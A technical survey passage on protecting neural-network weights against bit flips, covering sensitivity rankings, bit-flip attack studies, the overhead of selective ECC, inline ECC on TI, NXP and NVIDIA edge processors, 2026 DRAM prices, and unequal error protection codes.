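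Galil and colleagues' one-pass ranking adds the size of the weight to a score of this type. They compared several scores on their 48 image classifiers. Some networks withstood flips chosen by size but not those chosen by curvature, and others did the reverse. The combined score was the most reliable. It also depended little on the random noise used as input. Over ten repeats on five networks, the accuracy reduction had a standard deviation of 0.02.

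Curvature is harder to compute because the full table of H<sub>ij</sub> values, the Hessian matrix, has an entry for every pair of weights. For ResNet-18 that would be over 100 trillion entries. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, avoid storing it. Their tool finds the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply (the top eigenvectors v<sub>i</sub>, with curvatures λ<sub>i</sub>) by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. It then scores the weights with

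score = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub>·θ)v<sub>i</sub>

This sum approximates the Hessian multiplied by the list of weights, rather than the curvature of each weight, so the ranking again depends on weight size. Suppose two weights of 0.1 and 1.0 share a scale factor, have curvatures of 4 and 1, and do not interact. A sign flip in the smaller weight should do four times as much harm, but the formula scores the smaller weight 0.4 and the larger one 1.0. The tool can also add up the curvature of all the weights in a layer. That total helps to compare layers, though a big layer can have a high total just because it has many weights.

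Fault injection can rank layers without a formula. The tester flips random bits in one layer, measures accuracy, restores the layer and repeats until the average settles. Using the same error rate for every layer makes large layers look worse because they receive more flips, while using the same number of flips makes small layers look worse. In VGG19's first layer, for example, Schmedding and colleagues classed 95.8% of the weights as important on ImageNet, but the layer has only 1,728 weights, so it supplies less than 1% of the network's top-1% list. Layer averages also hide isolated harmful weights. Schmedding and colleagues found some in late layers, where a designer protecting only the early layers would miss them.

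Progressive bit search calculates the slope of the loss for each bit, so it handles INT8 correctly. An INT8 weight equals s(−128b<sub>7</sub> + 64b<sub>6</sub> + … + b<sub>0</sub>), where s is the quantization scale and each b is 0 or 1. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, the slope is −128sg for the sign bit and 64sg for the next bit. With s = 0.01 and g = −0.3, these slopes are +0.384 and −0.192. If both bits are 0, setting the sign bit to 1 should raise the loss by about 0.384, while setting the next bit to 1 should lower it. The search recalculates the slopes after every flip it keeps, so it takes earlier flips into account. It runs one trial per layer to choose each flip, so finding ten flips in a 50-layer network takes about 500 trials.

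The output is a short chain of flips, each chosen on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. To turn that into a list of thousands of weights to guard, a designer has to run the search again and again, excluding the bits already on the list. The search can also miss much worse combinations, because it always takes the best next step. In Galil and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16, five flips from progressive bit search removed 30.1% of accuracy, while five from the size ranking removed 99.3%. (It is unclear whether both attacks ran on the same number format.)

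### Checking curvature scores against every bit

Weng and colleagues tested their scores on four networks small enough that they could flip every bit. Three were versions of a network that compresses sensor data on a chip at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The chip stores all of the network's weights in on-chip memory. The medium version has 2,120 weights of six bits each. The fourth network sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes.

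A bit counted as sensitive if flipping it raised the average compression error at all or, for the photographs, caused even one mistake on 8,313 images that the undamaged network classified correctly. These thresholds are very low, so the shares below overstate how many bits are dangerous. The last three columns show how well each ranking of the sign bits matched the measured harm, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

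| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Storage order | Gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small compressor | 10,240 | 100% | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Medium compressor | 12,720 | 63.5% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Large compressor | 61,344 | 6.5% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 459,520 | 82.7% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Curvature did best in every row, though its lead over the gradient was modest. (For the medium compressor, the paper's text gives 0.51 where its chart gives 0.75.) In the CIFAR-10 classifier, taking the weights in the order the software stores them did almost as well. That order probably follows the sequence of layers, so much of the useful information there may have been that early layers matter more.

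Bit position predicted harm better than any score did. When the researchers ranked all the bits together, taking every sign bit first, then every second bit and so on, the match with measured harm was between 0.46 and 0.68. Ordering the weights within each position by curvature improved the match by at most 0.04. The tool always ranks every sign bit above every second bit, which Weng and colleagues acknowledge is not ideal, since some second-bit flips do more harm than some sign flips.

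To protect all the most harmful bits, a designer needs a much longer list than those correlations might suggest. In the medium compressor, the curvature ranking had to include about 18% of all bits before it contained the most harmful 1%. Sign bits make up 16.7% of that network's bits, so the list included all of them and a few second bits. For that purpose, the score was no better than simply protecting every sign bit.

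Two established shortcuts for fault testing also missed sensitive bits. BinFI looks for the lowest harmful bit in each weight and assumes that all higher bits are harmful too. It missed 676 of the medium compressor's 8,080 sensitive bits because harm does not always rise with bit position. StatFI tests a random sample of bits, and even its more thorough version missed 76% of the sensitive bits in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Random sampling can estimate average harm well, but it is a poor way to identify individual sensitive bits.

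Weng and colleagues also tested whether a list of sensitive bits built from single flips still works when many bits flip together. They expected radiation to flip a bit in each chip about every 15 seconds, or 960 times between the four-hourly reloads of the weights. In 14,000 simulated runs with 960 random flips each, protecting every bit that was sensitive on its own prevented all errors. This suggests that, for random faults, bits that are harmless alone stay harmless in combination. But the protected bits made up 63.5% of the total, and finding them required flipping every bit, which is not feasible for larger networks.

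### Gradient scores on larger networks

Schmedding and colleagues tested the Taylor score on three ImageNet classifiers with FP32 weights. They flipped two random bits in one weight at a time, because ordinary error correction would repair a single flip. They called a weight critical if the network then misclassified nearly every image it had classified correctly before.

| Network | Critical among 1,000 random weights | Among the 100 largest weights | Among the 500 with the highest Taylor scores |
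|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.3% | 1% | 98% |
| Inception v3 | 2.7% | 12% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 4% | 71.4% |

The Taylor score was far better than size at finding critical weights. This is consistent with Galil and colleagues' success with size rankings, because they flipped only sign bits and chose weights only from early layers. A fault in an exponent can make a small weight enormous.

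However, the hit rates in the last column look too high. About half of all random two-bit faults in an FP32 number touch only fraction bits, and such a fault can't double or halve the weight. Changes that small seem unlikely to ruin a network, yet the results imply that many did. The paper also gives 71.4% for VGG19 in a later chart. The large gap between the Taylor score and random choice is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful. The experiment did not include INT8.

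The advantage was smaller in a driving simulation. Random faults in a network that steered a simulated car along a straight road caused crashes in 5.8% of runs, and faults in its highest-scoring weights caused crashes in 12%. The score measures harm to the network's output on recorded examples, and a moving car can recover from some bad outputs before it crashes.

### Scale factors and biases

A quantised model also contains a small number of values that do more harm than its weights when corrupted, and a ranking of INT8 weights omits them. A fault in a scale factor, for example, distorts a whole group or layer. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei) describes hardware that divides each layer's results by a scale factor to fit them back into eight bits. Flipping the top bit of a factor of 134 (10000110) changes it to 6 (00000110), so the results come out about 22 times too large and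 most of them are clipped to the limits of the INT8 range.

A single flip like this reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in more than half of the ResNet-18 layers tested and 35% of those in ResNet-50. Layers near the input were more sensitive, while layers with a bypass connection were less sensitive because the bypass carries undamaged data around the fault.

A compiler may store scale factors outside the memory region that holds the weights. On the AMD accelerator that Gongye and Fei tested, it writes them into the program's instructions. In a small digit classifier, only 0.33% of the bits in the weight region caused a severe failure when flipped, compared with 22 to 35% of the bits in the code for each layer. Some flips in the code froze the device or crashed the program. Protecting only the weight region would have missed nearly all of the bits that caused severe failures.

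Biases are a similar weak point. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each sum of products. Most software stores it as a 32-bit integer because hardware adds up INT8 products in 32 bits. A flip in the top bit of a bias shifts the sum by about 2.1 billion, whereas the product of two INT8 numbers is at most 16,384. The parameters for batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's values in a steady range, usually have high precision too.

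In a Simon Fraser University master's thesis, *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) flipped every bit in three quantised networks and found that the most harmful bits clustered in these small regions. Abumandour then simulated an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights and flips random bits within the regions. The last two columns of the table show how many of 1,000 runs lost at least 10% of their accuracy after 32 flips.

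| Network | High-precision share of model | Median flips to reach guessing | Unprotected runs harmed | Runs harmed with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 1.5% | 7 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| DS-CNN (spoken keywords) | 4.1% | 10 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.5% | 14 | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder (machine noise) | 2.4% | 16 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.7% | 32 | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4% | not reached | 52.8% | 0.0% |

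In the thesis's main result, 14 bit flips cut DenseNet121's accuracy from 85% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. (Elsewhere the thesis gives an average of ten flips and a starting accuracy of 84%.) The attacker chose the bits at random from about 340,000 of the model's more than 58 million, and needed no gradients or sample images.

The regions are small, so protecting them adds little run time or storage. Abumandour kept three copies of the high-precision values and had the software take a majority vote during inference. On a simulated low-power processor, this added 0.3% to the run time on average and 1.36% at worst. The two extra copies increase storage by about 1% in DenseNet121 and by 8.2% in DS-CNN, the largest increase. For a designer with an INT8 model, protecting these values is a better first step than any ranking of the weights.

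The tests scattered flips at random over all three copies, so they rarely hit the same bit in two copies. An attacker who chose the locations could make the vote return the wrong value by flipping the same bit in two copies. The scheme also leaves the INT8 weights unprotected, so it does not stop an attacker who knows those weights and can run a progressive bit search.

### When a ranking goes out of date

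A ranking depends on the weights, the scale factors and the examples used to compute it, and a model update can change all three. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, alters the weights and therefore the gradients and curvatures. If it raises the largest weight in a group from 1.27 to 2.54, the scale factor doubles when the maker requantises the model, and the estimated harm of a sign flip in any one of that group's weights quadruples. Requantising an unchanged network can have a similar effect if the new settings group the weights differently or cut off extreme values. A new task can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same, because the loss measures different mistakes.

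Few studies have measured this drift directly. The closest evidence comes from Schmedding and colleagues, who compared networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The most important 1% of ResNet-50's weights were mainly in early layers for CIFAR-10 but in later layers for ImageNet. VGG19's important weights were in similar layers for both data sets, but their individual positions only partly overlapped. Light fine-tuning would probably change a ranking less than training on a different data set does, but none of these studies measured how much less.

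Retraining can also change how well a network tolerates faults overall. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small digit classifier to resist deliberately altered images and then set random weights to zero. Once more than about 20% of the weights were faulty, it lost accuracy noticeably faster than a normally trained version. Pruning had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence, because the study used only five runs per setting and the standard deviation of accuracy reached 31 percentage points at intermediate fault rates. The study also didn't test whether the ranking of individual weights changed.

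A designer should therefore repeat the ranking for every release, using the exact integers, scale factors and compiled file that will go on the device, and then check how many of the new top-ranked weights the old protection covers. Fault tests can then compare the highest-ranked unguarded weights with a random sample of the rest. If faults in the random sample do as much damage, the score isn't working for that model. For deliberate faults, the designer can run progressive bit search with all guarded bits off limits. A single search can miss the worst combination of flips, so the designer can repeat it with different examples and with starting flips taken from the other rankings.

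Random tests alone can't show that the unguarded bits are safe. If 1,000 random single-bit faults cause no serious failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. ResNet-18 has 93.5 million weight bits, so up to about 280,000 of them could still each cause a serious failure.

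## From a list of weights to protected memory: the real overhead

Once a designer has chosen which weights to guard, the device has to identify them every time it reads them. The data it uses to do this can take up more memory than the protection itself. Memory hardware also works in fixed units, so guarding one weight usually means guarding its neighbours too. Both effects add to the overhead of selective protection like that reported by Galil and colleagues, in which guarding 1% of ResNet-50's weights nearly eliminated the damage from a ten-flip attack.

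The illustrative calculations below assume an INT8 ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights (25.6 MB), of which the designer protects 250,000, or about 1%.

### The list is bigger than the copies

If the device keeps two extra copies of each guarded weight's sign bit and takes a majority vote, the copies come to 500,000 bits, or 0.06 MB, which is 0.24% of the model. But the device must also record which weights the copies belong to. An address takes 25 bits, because 24 bits can number only 16.8 million positions. A plain list of 250,000 addresses therefore takes 0.78 MB, over twelve times as much as the copies. Together they take 0.84 MB, or 3.3% of the model. SECDED on every weight would take 3.2 MB, so the selective scheme saves about three-quarters of the storage, far less than the 99% that guarding 1% of the weights might suggest.

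A map with one bit per weight, set to 1 if the weight is protected, is no improvement, because it takes 3.2 MB, as much as SECDED needs for the whole model.

Storing the gaps between guarded weights shrinks the list to about 0.27 MB, because the average gap is about 102 weights and one byte is usually enough to store it. Compression can't do much better if the guarded weights are scattered at random, because identifying each one takes at least 8.1 bits on average, or 0.25 MB in total. A gap list suits hardware that reads a layer from start to finish. To start in the middle, the hardware would need extra markers.

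The list also needs protection. If a bit flips in an address, the device applies the two stored sign bits to the wrong weight. About half the time, they should differ from that weight's own sign bit and override it in the majority vote, so the protection itself flips the sign. An error in a gap list is worse because it shifts every position from there to the next marker. SECDED on the plain address list adds another 0.1 MB.

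Protecting every sign bit can take less memory than protecting 1% of them. SECDED adds 8 check bits for every 64 sign bits, so covering all 25.6 million sign bits takes 0.4 MB and needs no list. This is less than half the memory needed for the plain list and its copies, though slightly more than the 0.33 MB needed for the gap list and its copies. SECDED protects each bit less strongly than a majority vote does, but here it covers every sign bit in the network, including those of harmful weights that the ranking missed.

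### Scattered weights spread the protection

Processors rarely fetch one weight at a time. They read words of perhaps 8 bytes and copy data from DRAM into faster memory in blocks called cache lines, often 64 bytes long. Inside the DRAM chip, a read opens a whole row, which may hold 2 KB. If each weight independently has a 1% chance of being on the list, the chance that a word, cache line or row of n weights contains at least one listed weight is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

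The table shows the overhead of protecting every unit that contains a listed weight. It assumes SECDED with 8 check bits per 64 data bits, except in the first row, where each byte needs 5 check bits. The map uses one bit per unit to mark which units are protected.

| Unit | Units guarded | Check bits | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight (1 byte) | 1% | 0.16 MB | 3.2 MB | 3.36 MB |
| 8-byte word | 7.7% | 0.25 MB | 0.40 MB | 0.65 MB |
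| 64-byte cache line | 47% | 1.52 MB | 0.05 MB | 1.57 MB |
| 512-byte block | 99.4% | 3.18 MB | 0.006 MB | 3.19 MB |
| 2 KB row | practically 100% | 3.20 MB | 0.002 MB | 3.20 MB |

Smaller units require a larger map to mark which ones are protected, but larger units include more weights that are not on the list. On average, only 1.35 of the 64 weights in a protected cache line are listed. Of the units compared here, the 8-byte word needs the least storage. It protects all eight bits of each listed weight and still takes less storage than the plain address list and sign copies.

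That low total depends on packing the check bits together without gaps. The hardware must then count the guarded words before a given word to find its check bits. Giving every word a fixed place for its check bits avoids the counting but takes the full 3.2 MB again, even if the designer guards only 1% of the weights.

Guarded weights touch fewer words and cache lines when they are clustered. In aligned runs of 16, they would touch 1% of the 8-byte words and 3.9% of the cache lines. Harmful weights cluster to some extent in early layers, which can be very small. ResNet-50's first eleven convolution layers, including one on a bypass connection, have 222,400 weights in total, or 0.9% of the network. SECDED on all of them would take 28 KB, and if the compiler stored them together, the device would need only a start and an end address.

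This range may not protect ResNet-50 as well as Galil and colleagues' 250,000 chosen weights did, because both progressive bit search and Schmedding and colleagues' ranking also picked out weights in later layers of ResNets. The overhead of protecting the range is low enough to make it worth testing, but an attacker could choose weights outside it.

### Selecting by weight, bit plane, layer or address range

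A designer can avoid a long list by choosing larger groups of bits. The table compares the options for the same ResNet-50.

| Selection by | Bookkeeping | Wasted coverage | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.27–0.78 MB for 250,000 weights | little if the hardware can guard single weights, much if it guards lines | new list and new copies |
| Bit plane | a fixed rule | the chosen bits of every harmless weight | same rule, new check bits |
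| Layer | under 1 KB for all layers | every harmless weight in the chosen layers | new choice of layers if the ranking has changed |
| Address range | a few hardware registers | everything else in the range, plus any memory the chip reserves | check that the new model still fits the range |

Bit planes are the easiest to maintain because the sign bit stays in the same position in every byte, even though retraining can change which weights are harmful. They are harder for the hardware because each sign bit is stored with seven other bits, so checking a codeword of 64 sign bits means reading 64 weights. This adds little work when the device is reading a whole layer anyway, but if it needs only one weight, it has to read 63 others.

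Layer selection, which Rahaman and colleagues also use in *SANAI*, needs far less bookkeeping than a list of weights but misses isolated harmful weights in other layers.

FeatherGuard bases its protection on both bit position and layer, and stores its bookkeeping in memory the processor already has. Lee and colleagues encode the four highest exponent bits in one of two ways, depending on the layer's weights. Leakage usually discharges a DRAM cell, so the encodings reduce the number of charged cells that hold these bits. A flag for each 4 KB page of memory records the encoding in a spare bit of the page table, which the processor uses to locate data. A 25.6 MB model would need about 6,250 flags and no extra storage.

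The method needs a processor with a page table, which most microcontrollers lack. It also assumes that layers are larger than pages. In the FP32 networks that Lee and colleagues describe, an average layer takes 4 MB and the smallest takes 6 KB. The smallest would take 1.5 KB in INT8, so several layers could share a page unless the compiler left space between them.

### What commercial edge processors allow

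Some edge processors already let software choose which DRAM addresses to protect. They use *inline ECC*, which stores check bits in the same memory chips as the data. This requires no extra memory chips or wiring, but it leaves less memory for programs, and the processor has to fetch the check bits over the same connection as the data.

Texas Instruments (2024) describes such a system in the reference manual for its AM67 and TDA4VEN processors. Software writes the start and end of each protected range into registers, and the memory controller then applies SECDED to reads and writes inside the range. The registers omit the lowest 16 bits of each address, so a range can only grow or shrink in steps of 64 KB. These steps are small enough to select layers. The first eleven convolution layers of ResNet-50 would fit into four steps, or 256 KB.

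Protecting only a small range does not save memory capacity, however. For every 512 bytes of data, the controller reserves 64 bytes for check bits, and it does this throughout the DRAM even if most of it is unprotected. Turning ECC on therefore removes one-ninth of the memory from use, whether it protects 1% of the model or all of it. On a device with 1 GB, that is about 114 MB, more than four times the size of the whole ResNet-50.

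*Enabling TI's inline ECC for DDR*, Texas Instruments' developer notes for related processors, gives an example that protects 192 MB on a board with 4 GB of DRAM, or under 5% of the memory. The software still reduces the available memory by 512 MB, slightly more than the ninth of DRAM that the hardware takes.

Protecting a smaller range does save start-up time. DRAM contains arbitrary data when it powers up, so software has to write to every protected location before the controller can check it. *Deploying DDR Inline ECC on TDA4VE*, an August 2026 Texas Instruments application note by Meng, Bai and Song, reports that this took about 147 milliseconds for 4 GB, using the chip's dedicated data-transfer unit. At the same rate, a 25.6 MB model would take about one millisecond.

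Meng and colleagues name neural-network parameters among the data a designer might protect selectively, though they generally recommend protecting all DRAM in systems that need safety certification. They also say that partial protection reduces memory overhead. That is hard to reconcile with the one-ninth rule in the company's other documents, so a buyer should check how much memory remains on the actual chip.

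Texas Instruments also warns that the controller corrects the data it delivers but leaves the flipped bit in DRAM. Software has to write the correct value back before a second flip hits the same codeword.

#### The cost in bandwidth

Reading weights in order requires at least one 64-byte block of check data for every eight blocks of weights, or 12.5% more traffic. Scattered reads can require one block of check data for each block of weights, which doubles the traffic. Texas Instruments' processors reduce the extra traffic with a small cache that holds 128 blocks of check data, enough to cover 64 KB of weights.

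Measurements on a real board show a larger loss than the 12.5% minimum. Critical Link, which makes a module built around a Texas Instruments AM62x processor, reports in *Memory Bandwidth* that turning on ECC cut memory bandwidth by 31.3%. The average loss over all its benchmarks was 17.33%, partly because the processor limited some tests. Above 85 °C, the DRAM needs refreshing twice as often, and ECC and faster refresh together cut bandwidth by 39.5%.

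None of these benchmarks was a neural network, so a real model could slow down more or less than they did. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a performance loss of only 2 to 3% for ECC on graphics processors. A network that spends most of its time calculating would lose little speed on either kind of chip, but one that spends most of its time waiting for weights could lose speed nearly in proportion to the 31% drop in bandwidth on the AM62x.

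#### NXP: coarse regions and small windows

The i.MX 8M Plus, an edge processor from NXP, gives coarser control over which memory is protected. According to *i.MX 8M Plus Inline ECC function*, a guide on NXP's community site, the chip reserves one-eighth of its DRAM, or 256 MB on a 2 GB board. Software can switch protection on or off in up to eight regions, seven of which are the same size, at least 1/64 of the memory. That minimum is 32 MB on a 2 GB board, larger than the entire INT8 ResNet-50, so protecting only the model's early layers would mean placing them in a separate region from the rest.

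On boards with 3, 6 or 12 GB of memory, the controller also divides the memory into thirds and applies the settings for the first third to the other two, so a designer cannot protect one region without protecting two more.

Protecting only selected regions of memory still helps speed. According to *drivers*, notes by NXP engineers Sun and Fan on the software that sets up this feature, reading unprotected regions carries no performance penalty. A designer can therefore protect the weights and leave large image buffers unprotected, as Texas Instruments also advises for its own chips.

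NXP's i.MX RT1170 microcontroller has a much higher storage overhead per byte for protecting external memory. NXP's *i.MX RT1170 ECC Application* (2022) gives 32 check bits for every 32 data bits, an overhead of 100%. The code adds four check bits to each group of four data bits, so it can correct one flip in every group, up to eight in a 32-bit word. On-chip memory uses only 8 check bits per 64 data bits, or 7 per 32.

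Address ranges are far more useful here. According to the support answer in *Clarification Required on ECC Support for External Memory Interfaces*, the chip has three such controllers for external memory, each with four configurable address ranges. If check bits take up space only for data inside those ranges, as the answer suggests, protecting ResNet-50's first eleven convolution layers would take 0.22 MB, against 25.6 MB for the full model. The RT1180, a related microcontroller, has no equivalent, so a device maker can't assume that protection will carry over from one NXP chip to another.

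#### NVIDIA: usually all or nothing

NVIDIA's ECC documentation describes protecting the whole DRAM and gives no way to choose address ranges. In NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, which covers a high-end edge computer, inline ECC reserves 1/16 of the memory. With certain Micron chips, the computer can instead store check bits in a separate area inside the memory device, which keeps the full capacity available and improves bandwidth. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*, for a newer release of its vehicle software, also reports no loss of capacity or bandwidth. Where such memory is available, there is much less reason to protect only some of the weights.

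Older NVIDIA systems show that memory layout can affect overhead more than the error-correcting code does. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform* describes a vehicle computer whose code uses 10 check bits for every 256 data bits, or 3.9%. But the controller reserves one-eighth of the memory, reducing 32 GB to 28 GB, because it stores the check bits for seven 512-byte blocks in an eighth block. The bandwidth loss reaches 10 to 12%, but only when the system uses more than 100 GB per second.

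Cheaper NVIDIA modules may offer no DRAM protection. A reply in *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, states that the Orin Nano module does not support ECC and that only the AGX Orin Industrial does. In *How do I check or test Memory ECC feature on AGX Orin*, a user of the industrial module quotes documentation that ECC leaves 7/8 of the memory available and reports seeing 56 GB.

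| Processor | What software can select | Memory set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments TDA4 family | address ranges in 64 KB steps | 1/9 of DRAM |
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus | regions of at least 1/64 of DRAM | 1/8 of DRAM |
| NXP i.MX RT1170, external memory | four windows per controller | as much again as the protected data |
| NVIDIA IGX Thor | all DRAM | 1/16, or none with certain Micron chips |
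| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | no DRAM ECC | none |

#### Updating a protected model

On these processors, the bootloader, the software that starts the device, normally sets up the protected ranges. In Texas Instruments' *DDR*, a guide to its Linux software, a partial range is an entry in the bootloader's description of the memory. If a new model outgrows its range, or the compiler moves its important layers, the device maker may have to update the bootloader as well as the model. A failed bootloader update can leave a device unable to start, so reserving spare room in the original range is safer.

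On the RT1170, NXP's instructions also require the device maker to permanently burn a fuse in the chip before using ECC on external memory. The maker therefore has to decide before shipping whether to enable protection. Software can still choose the windows, so the maker can later change which weights are protected.

### What the extra memory costs in 2026

Reserving one-ninth of the DRAM raises the price of each usable gigabyte by 12.5%, and reserving one-eighth raises it by 14.3%. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reports that the price of the same DRAM chip more than doubled in a year and reached a record high for the nineteenth month in a row. In a device with one such chip, reserving a ninth takes about $3 of memory out of use, compared with less than $1.55 a year earlier. Edge devices often use low-power DRAM, which is priced differently,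 so these dollar figures are only a rough guide.

The rise is even sharper in market-wide figures. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore grew about 4.5-fold, though some of this may reflect a shift towards expensive memory for AI servers.

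The memory in phones and small devices is rising in price too. In *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce projected that prices would rise by around 8 to 13% in the third quarter. Older designs also face a supply problem. In *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* (2025), TrendForce expected major suppliers to cut or end production of LPDDR4X, an older type of low-power DRAM, in 2025 and 2026, although many mobile processors could not use its successor.

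TrendForce forecasts that prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 will rise a further 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20% for NAND flash, which many larger devices use to store model files (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026).

A maker can't buy an extra ninth of a memory chip, so the cost rises in steps. If the software already leaves 114 MB of a 1 GB chip unused, the maker doesn't need to buy more memory for inline ECC. If it doesn't, the maker has to shrink the software or buy the next size up, which is often twice as large. On the Texas Instruments and i.MX 8M Plus chips, protecting fewer weights would not avoid that purchase, because the controller reserves the same amount of DRAM either way.

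## Stronger codes for the high-order bits

The inline ECC in commercial edge processors applies one code to every bit in a protected range. The designer of a new chip can instead use *unequal error protection*, which gives a stronger code to the bits whose errors do the most harm and a weaker code, or none, to those whose errors do the least.

The simplest version keeps more copies of some bits than of others. *Efficient Repetition Coding for Deep Learning Towards Implementation Using Emerging Non-Volatile Memory* (Fuengfusin, Tamukoh and colleagues, 2023) does this for FP32 weights. Its code takes as much memory as three full copies of the weights but performs almost as well as eleven. At a 10% bit error rate, a majority vote among eleven copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three copies. The code is meant for new types of memory with frequent write errors. On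 most edge devices, tripling the weight memory would cost too much.

Protecting a lower bit sometimes preserves more accuracy than protecting a higher one. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that chose which bit positions to protect in ResNet-18's weights by their effect on accuracy, and it picked some lower exponent bits ahead of higher ones. One reason is that changing a 0 to a 1 usually does more harm than the reverse. The exponent of 0.5, for example, is 01111110. Flipping its highest bit makes the weight enormous, but the next bit is already 1, so flipping it only shrinks the weight to almost zero.

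### How many low-order bits can go unguarded?

Mubarik and colleagues at the chip maker AMD based their design on a much broader set of measurements. Their paper has been accepted at MICRO 2026, a computer-architecture conference. For each bit position, they flipped that bit in every number in a chosen set of computed values and measured the model's output. These values were mainly attention scores in models that use attention, and the outputs of convolution layers in the others.

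The 16 models included image generators, language models, image classifiers and a speech recogniser. The team ran them in FP32 and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but only seven fraction bits. The limits in the table come from the most sensitive model in each format, an approach that later serves as a design rule. The last two columns show how far the limits fall when one particle flips two or three neighbouring bits.

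| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Low bits that can go unguarded | With two adjacent flips | With three adjacent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A bit counted as safe if flipping it raised a language model's perplexity by no more than 1%, or lowered a classifier's accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The paper's summary applies a 1% limit to all the models, but the image generators had a looser test, in which the limit was the last bit before picture quality dropped by more than 5 decibels from one position to the next. All three limits in the table come from image generators, and a stricter test of picture quality lowered those limits.

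The FP32 limit is also less certain than the other two. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the two most sensitive models in both 16-bit formats, ran out of memory in FP32, so that limit comes from another image generator, PixArt-α.

Models that suit edge devices tolerated much more. In all three formats, MobileNetV3-Large stayed within its accuracy limit when any one fraction bit was flipped in every targeted value. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 also tolerated flips in the lowest exponent bit. The hardware therefore lets software leave more bits unprotected for models that tolerate more errors. In FP16, software can leave 9 bits unprotected instead of 6 for a group that includes Llama-3 8B and the speech recogniser, and 10 for image classifiers. A three-bit tag on each 128-byte cache line records the format and the setting, which adds 0.29% to storage.

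Above these limits, the harm can grow quickly. In a milder test on Llama-3 8B, the team flipped one bit position in 1% of the targeted FP16 values. Perplexity rose from 6.64 to 7.01 when they flipped the second-lowest exponent bit, and to 98.6 when they flipped the next higher bit. The accuracy of ViT-L/16, an image classifier, fell less sharply for that same higher bit, from 80.2% to 73.4%.

### One code with three levels of protection

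The design packs eight BF16 numbers (128 bits) into a codeword with 8 check bits. With four low bits of each number unprotected, the codeword is divided as follows.

| Bits | In each number | In the codeword | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and exponent | 9 | 72 | corrects one flip, meant to detect two |
| Upper fraction | 3 | 24 | corrects one flip |
| Low fraction | 4 | 32 | none |

Each guarded bit belongs to its own combination of parity checks, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the bit that flipped. In ordinary SECDED, every bit belongs to an odd number of checks. Suppose one bit belongs to checks 1, 2 and 3, and another to checks 1, 4 and 5. If both flip, check 1 changes twice and passes, while the other four fail. Any two flips make an even number of checks fail, which is how the decoder detects a double error.

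AMD's code also uses patterns with an even number of failed checks for single flips in the upper fraction bits. If an odd number of checks fail, the decoder looks for a flipped sign, exponent or check bit instead. It can tell the two groups apart in one clock cycle without a separate lookup.

With r check bits, there are 2<sup>r</sup> patterns, half of them odd. Of the odd patterns, r have a single failure and belong to the check bits themselves, which leaves 2<sup>r−1</sup> − r for sign and exponent bits. One even pattern means that no check failed, which leaves 2<sup>r−1</sup> − 1 for upper fraction bits. With 8 check bits, the 72 sign and exponent bits fit into 120 odd patterns, and the 24 upper fraction bits fit into 127 even ones. With 7 check bits, there would be only 57 odd patterns, too few for BF16.

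The team's BF16 circuit leaves five low bits unguarded, one more than their stress test allows, so the codeword has 16 upper fraction bits instead of 24. Mubarik and colleagues call this boundary conservative, which is true for FP16 and FP32 but not for BF16. The BF16 boundary still worked in a more realistic test, where one in 1,000 unguarded bits was wrong. ResNet-50's accuracy did not change, and the image generator's picture quality fell from about 33 to 29.8 decibels.

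### Weaker detection of double errors

The two uses of even patterns can conflict. If two sign or exponent bits flip, the resulting pattern may match that of an upper fraction bit. The decoder then flips that correct bit and leaves both errors in place. With 24 of the 127 even patterns in use, this would happen to about one in five such pairs if the patterns were evenly spread.

Mubarik and colleagues consider the risk small because these wrong corrections land in fraction bits, which matter less. But if a sign or exponent bit and an upper fraction bit both flip, they produce an odd pattern. On the same assumption, that pattern would belong to another sign or exponent bit more than half the time, and the decoder would flip that correct bit too.

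Such pairs should be rare if errors are independent. At a bit error rate of one in ten million, the team expects more than 10<sup>14</sup> hours between them. A permanently stuck bit is more dangerous because one more flip completes the pair. When the team injected three kinds of double error into two language models, scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, but scores on a programming test fell more.

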